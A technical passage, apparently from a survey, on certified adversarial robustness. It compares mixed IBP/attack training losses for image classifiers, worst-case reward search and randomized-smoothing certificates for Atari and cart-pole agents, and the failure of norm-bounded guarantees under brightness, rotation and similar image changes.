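BCL uses bounds and attacks one after the other. A mixed loss uses both in every update. The simplest, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average of the loss at an attacked image and the IBP bound on the loss:

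$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\text{attack}})+\alpha\,\overline L(x,\varepsilon),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is pure adversarial training, and at $\alpha=1$ it is pure IBP training. RADIAL also mixes two losses, but it combines its bound-based loss with the loss on unperturbed observations, so no setting of its weight turns it into adversarial training.

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the bound, so some value of $\alpha$ matches it exactly, but that value differs from image to image and is unknown during training. In the two-action network used to illustrate IBP, at $\varepsilon=0.6$, PGD found a loss of 0, the true maximum was 0.04 and the IBP bound was 5.76. A weight of 0.007 on the IBP bound would give about the right loss. A weight of 0.1 would give 0.576, which is 14 times too high, and a weight of 0.005 would give 0.029, which is too low.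 Because the mixed loss can be lower than the true maximum, a low value does not certify the network, and a separate verifier is needed after training.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls losses that can move between the two ends this way "expressive". For each rival class, its variant CC-IBP averages the correct class's lead in the network's outputs at the attacked image with the IBP lower bound on that lead, then computes the loss from these averages. Another variant, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) explains. This gives $L(x_{\text{attack}})^{1-\alpha}\,\overline L(x,\varepsilon)^{\alpha}$, in which a very large bound has less influence.

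SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the middle ground by shrinking the box instead of averaging. It finds an attacked image, then applies IBP to a small box around it:

$$L_{\text{SABR}}=\overline L(x_c,\lambda\varepsilon),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The centre $x_c$ is the attacked image, moved inwards if necessary to keep the small box inside the original one. With $\lambda=0$ only the attacked image remains, and with $\lambda=1$ the box is the full set of permitted images. In the two-action network at $\varepsilon=0.2$, the full box gave a loss bound of 0.64, although the true maximum was 0. A box a quarter as wide gives 0.04, because the width of the output interval falls by a factor of 4 and the squared error by a factor of 16. However, this bound does not cover images outside the small box.

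### Clean and certified accuracy

Researchers judge these methods by clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. Kaulen and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unreliable because each method has many settings and most papers report only one trade-off between the two accuracies. They searched 300 configurations per method and dataset and compared each method's best trade-offs.

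The table combines their results with those of Melis and colleagues, whose method AD-CERT is another mixed loss. For each retuned method, it shows the listed configuration with the highest certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and TinyImageNet has 200. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
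|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

At small perturbation budgets, mixing attacks with bounds improves both clean and certified accuracy over pure IBP by 6.6 to 11 points. At 8/255, it adds 3 to 4 points of clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled. After careful tuning, CROWN-IBP also beats IBP on both measures at 2/255, which is an exception to the claim that tighter relaxations train worse networks.

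The evidence behind the zeros for adversarial training is limited, because Melis and colleagues tried to verify only ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The zeros also do not mean that the networks were easy to fool. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 72.4 per cent of images correctly under a strong set of attacks, compared with 68.4 per cent for AD-CERT. Training with bounds made the network's robustness provable but left it somewhat less resistant to the attacks tested.

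AD-CERT uses that adversarially trained network as a teacher. In place of the loss at an attacked image, it measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean one:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{attack}})\big)+\alpha\,\overline L(x,\varepsilon).$$

This loss is lowest where the student matches the teacher, whereas an ordinary classification loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident. Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As $\alpha$ decreased, clean accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. They claim the highest certified accuracy among ordinary ReLU networks on every dataset, but the retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points ahead on TinyImageNet.

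All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

### What would change for an agent

None of the reinforcement learning methods described so far averages the attacked and bounded values of the same loss. RS-DQN would be the easiest to adapt, because its PGD and interval versions already provide the two losses to mix. SABR's small box would also suit large budgets, because at 15/255 a box with $\lambda=0.1$ reaches only 1.5/255 from its centre, close to the budget at which RADIAL trains well without a curriculum.

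The gains may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because $\alpha$ affects the agent's policy and therefore which states it trains on, whereas a classifier trains on the same images for any $\alpha$. Too much weight on the bound may produce an overly cautious agent that never reaches the difficult parts of a game, and then neither term of the loss provides any information about them.

The targets are a second difference. An image's label is fixed, whereas DQN computes its target from its own Q-values, so an error caused by the mixture can spread to earlier states. If the target ignores later attacks, the mixture also covers only one step. One way round this is to mix inside WocaR-RL's worst-attack operator. Let $\mathcal A_{\text{found}}$ be the actions that attacks have managed to provoke, including the agent's own choice, and $\mathcal A_{\text{relax}}$ the superset from a relaxation.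 The target would be

$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{found}}(s')}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{relax}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

For a fixed policy and fixed sets, this is still a contraction, because it averages two minimums that each change by no more than $Q$ does. Its fixed point and the true value under attack both lie between the relaxation's lower bound and the value under the attacks found.

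In the earlier example of accumulating slack, the relaxation admitted the wrong action in every state, although no perturbation could cause it, and this lowered the value from 10 to 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, the mixture gives 9, close to the true value of 10. But it gives 9 whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and if the attack has missed perturbations that cause the wrong action, the true value is 0.

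Tuning would also be harder in reinforcement learning than in classification. Classification results depend heavily on $\alpha$ and several other settings, and trying 300 configurations once each on one Atari game would take 3,600 hours at 12 hours per run. Reinforcement learning also has no obvious counterpart to certified accuracy as a tuning target, since the share of certified actions predicts an agent's score poorly and a certified return is infeasible to obtain for most games.

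## Testing trained agents: worst-case search, certificates from added noise and unfamiliar perturbations

An agent's return under a known attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, because a more damaging attack may exist. Several agents looked robust until evaluators attacked them with PA-AD or ran PGD for more steps. A guarantee that holds against later attacks requires a lower bound on the return. Evaluators can compute one by searching through all the actions that a relaxation allows, or by adding random noise to the agent's observations and deriving the bound statistically. Both methods cover only perturbations up to a stated size, and an agent may still fail when the image it receives is tilted or brightened.

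### Searching every possible action sequence

Oikarinen and colleagues call the result of a complete search the absolute worst-case reward (AWC). In each state, the search uses the same superset of possible actions as WocaR-RL's DQN version, computed from a relaxation's limits on the Q-values:

$$\Gamma(s)=\big\{a:\ \overline Q(s,a,\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \max_{y}\underline Q(s,y,\varepsilon)\big\}.$$

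The search tries every action in $\Gamma(s)$, continues from the state $s'$ that follows, and keeps the lowest total reward:

$$\text{AWC}(s)=\min_{a\in\Gamma(s)}\big[R(s,a)+\text{AWC}(s')\big].$$

WocaR-RL's critic learns to approximate a discounted version of this recursion. The search plays out each sequence in the environment instead, so it has no fitting error. The sequences it tries include the one that the strongest adversary would cause, so the lowest total cannot exceed the worst-case return.

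This argument requires a deterministic policy and a deterministic environment. If an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, one trial may yield 10 although the average is 5, so the minimum over such trials is not a bound on the expected return. The same problem arises when an agent samples its actions at random. In these tests, the A3C agents always take their most probable action, so their policies are deterministic.

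The amount of computation depends on how often the set contains more than one action. If two actions are possible at 10 of 80 steps, the search must follow about 1,000 sequences, compared with $10^{24}$ if two are possible at every step. A full search is therefore feasible only for robust agents and short stretches of play.

### Greedy worst-case reward

The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) follows a single sequence, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. Starting from a total of zero, it repeats four steps until the episode ends:

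1. Compute each action's Q-value on the unperturbed observation and its limits over all permitted perturbations.
2. Form the set $\Gamma(s)$ of possible actions.
3. Take the action in the set with the lowest unperturbed Q-value. For A3C, take the one with the lowest probability.
4. Add the reward to the total and move to the next state.

The full search includes the greedy sequence, so GWC is never below AWC in a deterministic setting. But GWC can be above or below the true worst-case return, because it has two errors in opposite directions.

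The greedy rule's estimate of the worst-case return can be too high because the rule picks the action that looks worst now, using Q-values that don't account for later attacks. In the earlier bridge example, if the adversary can provoke any action, the greedy rule picks the side road, worth 5, because the bridge has a nominal value of 10. The full search also tries the wrong action on the bridge and finds a return of 0. Q-values are also learned estimates, so the action with the lowest Q-value may not be the worst even without later attacks.

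GWC can be too low because the relaxation may allow actions that no perturbation can cause. In the two-action network used to illustrate IBP, no permitted perturbation at $\varepsilon=0.2$ made the agent go right, but IBP could not rule that action out, so the greedy rule would select it.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on the start of the Atari game Freeway, where a full search was possible. They checked whether RADIAL's DQN agent would still earn its first point within 80 frames. At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, apparently in units of 1/255, the greedy and absolute results agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes. In the other three, the agent earned the point in the greedy run, although some sequence of possible actions would have prevented it.

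Where the two agree, the greedy result is a lower bound on the worst case. But the check covers only one agent, and only the first of about 33 points it scores in a full game. Traps like the one at the bridge take time to develop, so greedy scores may be less accurate over whole games.

The next table gives the greedy score at a budget of 1/255 and the share of actions that the relaxation could certify as unchangeable. Oikarinen and colleagues report no A3C result for Freeway because A3C did not learn that game.

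| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 21 / 100% | 30.0 / 100% | 1,196.5 / 97.6% | 0 / 60.2% |
| RADIAL, DQN | 21 / 89.4% | 33.3 / 99.8% | 1,344.5 / 98.1% | 45,770 / 99.4% |
| RADIAL, A3C | 21 / 75.5% | – | 851.5 / 71.8% | 31,885 / 92.3% |

RADIAL's greedy score on RoadRunner is higher than its nominal score of 44,495. The difference is smaller than the standard error, but it shows that a "worst-case" score from a greedy rule isn't always lower than the nominal score.

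A low greedy score is hard to interpret if the network was not trained with bounds. The ordinary A3C agent won every point of Pong under PGD at 1/255, but its greedy score was −21, probably because its intervals were so wide that almost any action counted as possible. SA-DQN's greedy score of 0 on RoadRunner is also hard to interpret, since the agent scored 44,300 under PGD.

GWC also requires discrete actions, so it does not apply to robots with continuous motor commands. CAROL's rollout bound can be used for these robots instead, but it became uninformative after 10 to 20 steps for some of them.

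### Why a high share of certified actions can mislead

Zhang and colleagues had evaluated SA-DQN by its action certification rate, the share of its actions that are certified. This rate is a poor way to rank agents. On Pong, SA-DQN had a higher rate than RADIAL at 1/255 (1.000 against 0.894), but only RADIAL withstood PGD at 5/255.

The rate was correct at a budget of 1/255, where both agents won every point. But a certificate at that budget doesn't guarantee anything at a larger one. All of SA-DQN's actions could be safe at 1/255 even if a perturbation of 5/255 could change most of them.

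Even at a single budget, the rate counts every decision equally. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and its rate is 98 per cent, an adversary may be able to change 20 of them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that changing one early action can put the agent on an entirely different course.

The rate also measures whether the agent acts consistently, not whether it acts well. An agent that always takes the same action has a perfect rate. On Freeway, SA-DQN's rate was slightly higher than RADIAL's, but its greedy score was 10 per cent lower. Fischer and colleagues reported the average size of the perturbation that provably leaves an action unchanged for RS-DQN, which also doesn't measure whether the agent acts well.

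### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing needs neither a search over actions nor bounds on the network. The agent adds fresh random noise to each observation before it acts:

$$\tilde\pi(s_t)=\pi(s_t+\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and a perturbation shifts its centre. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, most noisy observations would be about as likely without the attack, so the attack cannot change the agent's average behaviour much.

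For a shift of total size $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance between the two distributions of noisy observations is

$$D_{\text{TV}}=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the distance is 0.197. An attack can therefore alter the outcome of at most about 20 per cent of episodes. If the return is always between 0 and 200 and averages 180 with noise alone, the average under attack is at least $180-0.197\cdot200=140.6$.

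Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, tighten this calculation by using the whole distribution of returns. Let $p$ be the distribution of noisy episodes without an attack and $J$ the return of an episode. They consider every distribution whose divergence from $p$ is at most $\epsilon_D$, a limit chosen to include everything the adversary can cause. The lowest mean return among these distributions equals

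$$\max_{\nu>0,\ \eta}\ \nu\Big[\eta-\mathbb E_{p}\,f^*\Big(\eta+\epsilon_D-\frac{J}{\nu}\Big)\Big].$$

The function $f$ defines the measure of divergence, and $f^*(x)=\max_{y>0}(xy-f(y))$. The variables $\nu$ and $\eta$ are Lagrange multipliers for the limit on divergence and for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The minimum over all distributions thus becomes a convex problem with two unknowns.

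The procedure has three steps:

1. Play 1,000 episodes with noise but no attack, and use their returns to find good values of $\nu$ and $\eta$.
2. Play 10,000 new episodes and estimate the expectation with those values held fixed.
3. Widen the estimate by a margin for sampling error, so that the resulting lower bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

Any values of $\nu$ and $\eta$ give a valid lower bound, so imprecision in the first step makes the bound looser but not false. The margin is about 1.6 per cent of the averaged quantity's possible range. Halving the margin would require four times as many episodes.

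The adversary may choose each perturbation after seeing the episode so far, which complicates the argument. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi showed in 2021 that any such adversary can be converted into one that uses its entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. Mu and colleagues rely on this reduction. Intuitively, squared changes add up, so shifting 100 observations by 0.01 each uses the same budget as shifting one by 0.1, and noise hides the two attacks equally well.

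*ReCePS*, by Mu and colleagues, misstates the distance for budgets on the sum of absolute changes. Its printed formula, $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma^2-1)$, gives 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no perturbation. The 2026 paper derives the version above, with $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$ and the 1 outside the brackets.

### How smoothing differs from relaxation

In SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, the adversary may change every reading by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. The budget for a smoothed policy instead covers the whole episode:

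$$\Big(\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, and $\|\delta_t\|_2$ is its Euclidean length. The two kinds of budget are not interchangeable. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for converting between norms. The rule implies that a Euclidean certificate of size $r$ over $d$ coordinates covers changes of up to $r/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate. A cart-pole episode of 200 steps with four sensor readings per step has 800 coordinates, so a certificate of size 1 covers changes of up to about 0.035 in each reading.

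Everett and colleagues attacked their cart-pole agent with changes of 0.075. Over 200 steps, these could add up to $0.075\cdot\sqrt{800}=2.1$, and an adversary with a total budget of 1 would use it up after 44 steps. With noise of 0.2, a shift of 2.1 gives a total variation distance very close to 1, so the simple bound guarantees no more than the lowest possible return. Smoothing therefore works better against an adversary who makes a few large changes than against one who makes small changes at every step.

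In exchange, smoothing treats both the agent and the environment as black boxes. It works for any type of network and in random environments, and its bound applies to the average return, which AWC cannot bound when outcomes are random. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing can split its many runs among any number of graphics cards and needs only enough memory to hold the model. Bound propagation typically needs a single pass, but its memory use can rule out large networks.

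However, the certificate applies only to an agent that keeps adding noise when it is in use. More noise gives stronger protection but makes the agent play less well, and Mu and colleagues found that too much lowered the reward. The certificate also holds with only 99 per cent confidence, whereas a relaxation's bounds hold with certainty.

Mu and colleagues compared their bounds with those of Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who split the range of possible returns at a series of thresholds and bound the probability of exceeding each one. The new bounds were tighter as the budget grew, particularly on Freeway, but the difference shrank when the agent used more noise. On cart-pole, certifying each budget took 0.016 seconds with the new method and 0.039 with the earlier one, while on Freeway both took 0.03 seconds. These times cannot include playing the 11,000 episodes, which would take far longer.

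The same approach can cover an adversary who changes the agent's actions directly. The budget is then the number of actions changed in an episode, and the defense is to have the agent sometimes choose a different action at random. In cart-pole, doing this more often made the agent more robust.

CROP, by Wu and colleagues (2021), combines smoothing with a search. As *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes it, CROP averages each action's Q-value over noisy observations. These averages change only gradually with the observation, so the gap between the two highest determines how large a perturbation the choice of action can withstand. To bound the return, CROP then enumerates the action changes that remain possible, much as AWC does. It also has a purely statistical bound, which Mu and colleagues found much weaker than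 their own.

### Risk aversion in training and the certified bound

Both *ReCePS* and the method of Kumar, Levine and Feizi bound the mean return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends such certificates to agents whose owners also care about how much the return varies. It replaces the mean with

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb E[R]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}[R],$$

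where $R$ is the return of an episode and a negative $\beta$ expresses risk aversion. Suppose the return is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is 1, but for $\beta=-0.6$ the value is about 0.72, so an agent with a certain return of 0.8 would be preferable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary mean.

In the experiments, risk aversion in training is a setting to tune, separate from the risk aversion in the certificate. The three tasks are landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander), with noise of standard deviation 0.05; cart-pole, with 0.2; and deciding when to repair a machine, with 0.5. On Lunar Lander and cart-pole, the budgets range from 0 to 1. For each task, the paper trains one agent to maximise the mean return and others with different negative values of $\beta$, then computes certificates at 99 per cent confidence. On Lunar Lander, it certifies every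 agent for the mean and for $\beta=-0.2$, $-0.4$ and $-0.6$.

Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound, even when the bound was on the ordinary mean. The effect was clearest at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the bound on the mean rose as the $\beta$ used in training decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The other two tasks showed the same rise and fall.

The machine task shows why moderate risk aversion can help. Wear runs from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2 before the machine reaches the last stage of wear and 5 afterwards. The best policy repairs the machine when wear reaches a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose an adversary makes wear appear one unit lower than it is. An agent with a threshold of 8 then repairs the machine at a true wear of 9, at a cost of 5, while an agent with a threshold of 6 repairs it at 7, at a cost of 2.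 With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs a machine that is still in good condition, and the frequent repairs lower the agent's return with or without an attack.

The size of the noise may also explain why risk-averse training helped most at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the total variation distance is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.2. Over most of the tested range, the certificate for the sum of absolute changes must therefore allow for an attack that alters almost every episode. The bound then drops close to the lowest return the calculation permits. Risk-averse training makes very bad episodes rarer, so it would raise that lowest return if the calculation takes it from the sampled episodes.

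If so, the bounds at large budgets may not be valid. At a budget of 1, an adversary can shift an observation by 20 standard deviations of the noise, far more than in any sample, so the agent's return could be lower than in any sampled episode. A safe calculation would have to use the lowest return possible in the task.

The paper also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, reasoning that the effects carry through the episode. This reasoning does not account for an adversary who waits for a critical moment. The reduction by Kumar, Levine and Feizi may justify the assumption for Euclidean budgets, but the paper does not derive it.

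### Tilted, blurred and brightened images

Every certificate described so far covers only perturbations of limited numerical size. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on changes that look minor to a person but can be numerically large. Each test applied the same simple change to every frame, and choosing it required no access to the agent's network.

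There were six kinds of change. The settings below are for BankHeist and Pong respectively:

- brightness and contrast, multiplying each pixel by 1.2 or 1.7 and adding 40
- blurring, replacing each pixel by the median of a square 5 or 3 pixels wide
- rotation by 1.4 or 3 degrees
- shifting the picture by one pixel in each direction, or by two pixels and one
- a change of perspective that moves the corners by up to 1 or 3 pixels
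- artefacts of the kind that image compression leaves behind

Korkmaz measures the damage as the share of the possible loss:

$$\text{impact}=\frac{\text{score without the change}-\text{score with it}}{\text{score without the change}-\text{lowest possible score}}.$$

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the agent got the lowest possible score. For ordinary agents, the simple changes did about as much damage as a gradient-based attack designed to alter the agent's action, and sometimes more. In the game JamesBond, the gradient attack had an impact of 0.45, and the change in brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91.

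Some of these changes were also harder to see than the gradient attack. Korkmaz estimated visibility with LPIPS, a measure that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and agrees well with human judgement. In Pong, the change of perspective scored 0.014, compared with 0.613 for the gradient attack. In BankHeist, however, blurring was more visible than the gradient attack.

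The next table compares SA-DDQN (SA-DQN with a common variant of DQN), RADIAL and an ordinary agent. Each cell gives their impacts in that order, averaged over 10 runs.

| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 / 0.959 / 0.971 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 / 1.000 / 0.984 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.992 / 1.000 / 0.996 |
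| Blurring | 0.003 / 0.985 / 0.983 | 0.805 / 0.901 / 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 / 0.992 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.990 |
| Shifting | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.989 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |

Robust training gave almost no protection against most of these changes, but the table does not show that it made agents more fragile. The settings had already been shown to defeat ordinary agents, so the robust agents could hardly do worse. Their largest disadvantage is 0.038, for compression artefacts in Pong. Where the gaps are large, the robust agents did better, most of all SA-DDQN on blurred BankHeist images.

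The evidence for greater fragility comes from a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely, with an impact close to 1, but barely affected the ordinary agent. Ordinary agents did better across a wide range of settings for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Korkmaz concludes that gaining robustness to norm-bounded perturbations can reduce robustness to other changes that people barely notice.

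The brightness result is surprising because SA-DQN had won every point of Pong and kept 98 per cent of its BankHeist score under PGD with a budget of 3/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, adding 3.1 to every pixel barely exceeds that budget. Either PGD missed a very simple harmful change, which is plausible because it had missed harmful perturbations before, or the agents in the two studies differed.

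Korkmaz offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Gradient attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects broad areas. Training that concentrates on fine detail might leave an agent more vulnerable to broad changes. This explanation fits SA-DDQN's resistance to blurring, but it applies better to training on attacks than to training on bounds. The box of permitted images includes uniform brightness changes of up to 1/255, so an agent trained on bounds has trained against those too.

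However, RADIAL scored far higher than ordinary DQN on RoadRunner against Belaire and colleagues' learned attacker, which moved the whole picture by several pixels. Robust training may therefore help against some changes outside its budget and hurt against others.

### What a norm-bounded guarantee covers

None of these failures contradicts a certificate. Moving a picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change 255 times the budget that SA-DQN and RADIAL trained for. Even the smallest harmful change in brightness was about three times that budget.

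Oikarinen and colleagues stated this limitation two years before Korkmaz's paper. They wrote that RADIAL addresses only norm-bounded perturbations and not, for instance, changes in the environment. They also warned that terms such as "certified defense" and "robustness" can sound very convincing to people who don't know the methods' limits. This is a sound defence of the guarantee, but it doesn't answer the stronger claim that robust training makes agents worse than ordinary ones at handling other changes. Only further experiments can settle that claim.

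Cullen and colleagues make a related argument about certified models in general, mostly with classifiers in mind. They note that certificates based on a norm are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts, and that an attacker can defeat a certificate by using a different norm. A defender has to block every harmful change because an attacker needs only one that the certificate leaves out.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would have a certificate everywhere, as would an agent that always presses the same button. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. For an agent, certifying an altered input is less of a problem as long as the attacker stays within the budget. If every state within $\varepsilon$ of the reported one leads to the same action, then the true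 state does too, and the attack has not changed the action at that step. This reasoning fails if the attacker exceeds the budget.

Cullen and colleagues warn that, in practice, users may treat a certificate as a general guarantee and neglect other protection, turning certification into "security theater". An attacker who can see the certificates may also learn where to look for harmful inputs. In response to the argument that partial protection is better than none, Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security, but object that the word "guarantee" may lead people to rely on them too much.

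They recommend designing certificates for the threats that matter in a given application. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest something similar for RADIAL, whose bounds could in principle cover rotations or changes in colour and brightness. Brightness is a good candidate because a uniform change adds the same unknown number to every pixel. A box that includes a change of 20 would also include images in which each pixel changes separately, and IBP bounds over it would be very loose. CROWN or a zonotope could represent the change with a single coefficient shared by all pixels, which should give much tighter bounds. This certificate would cover only brightness, so rotation, blurring and shifting would each need their own.
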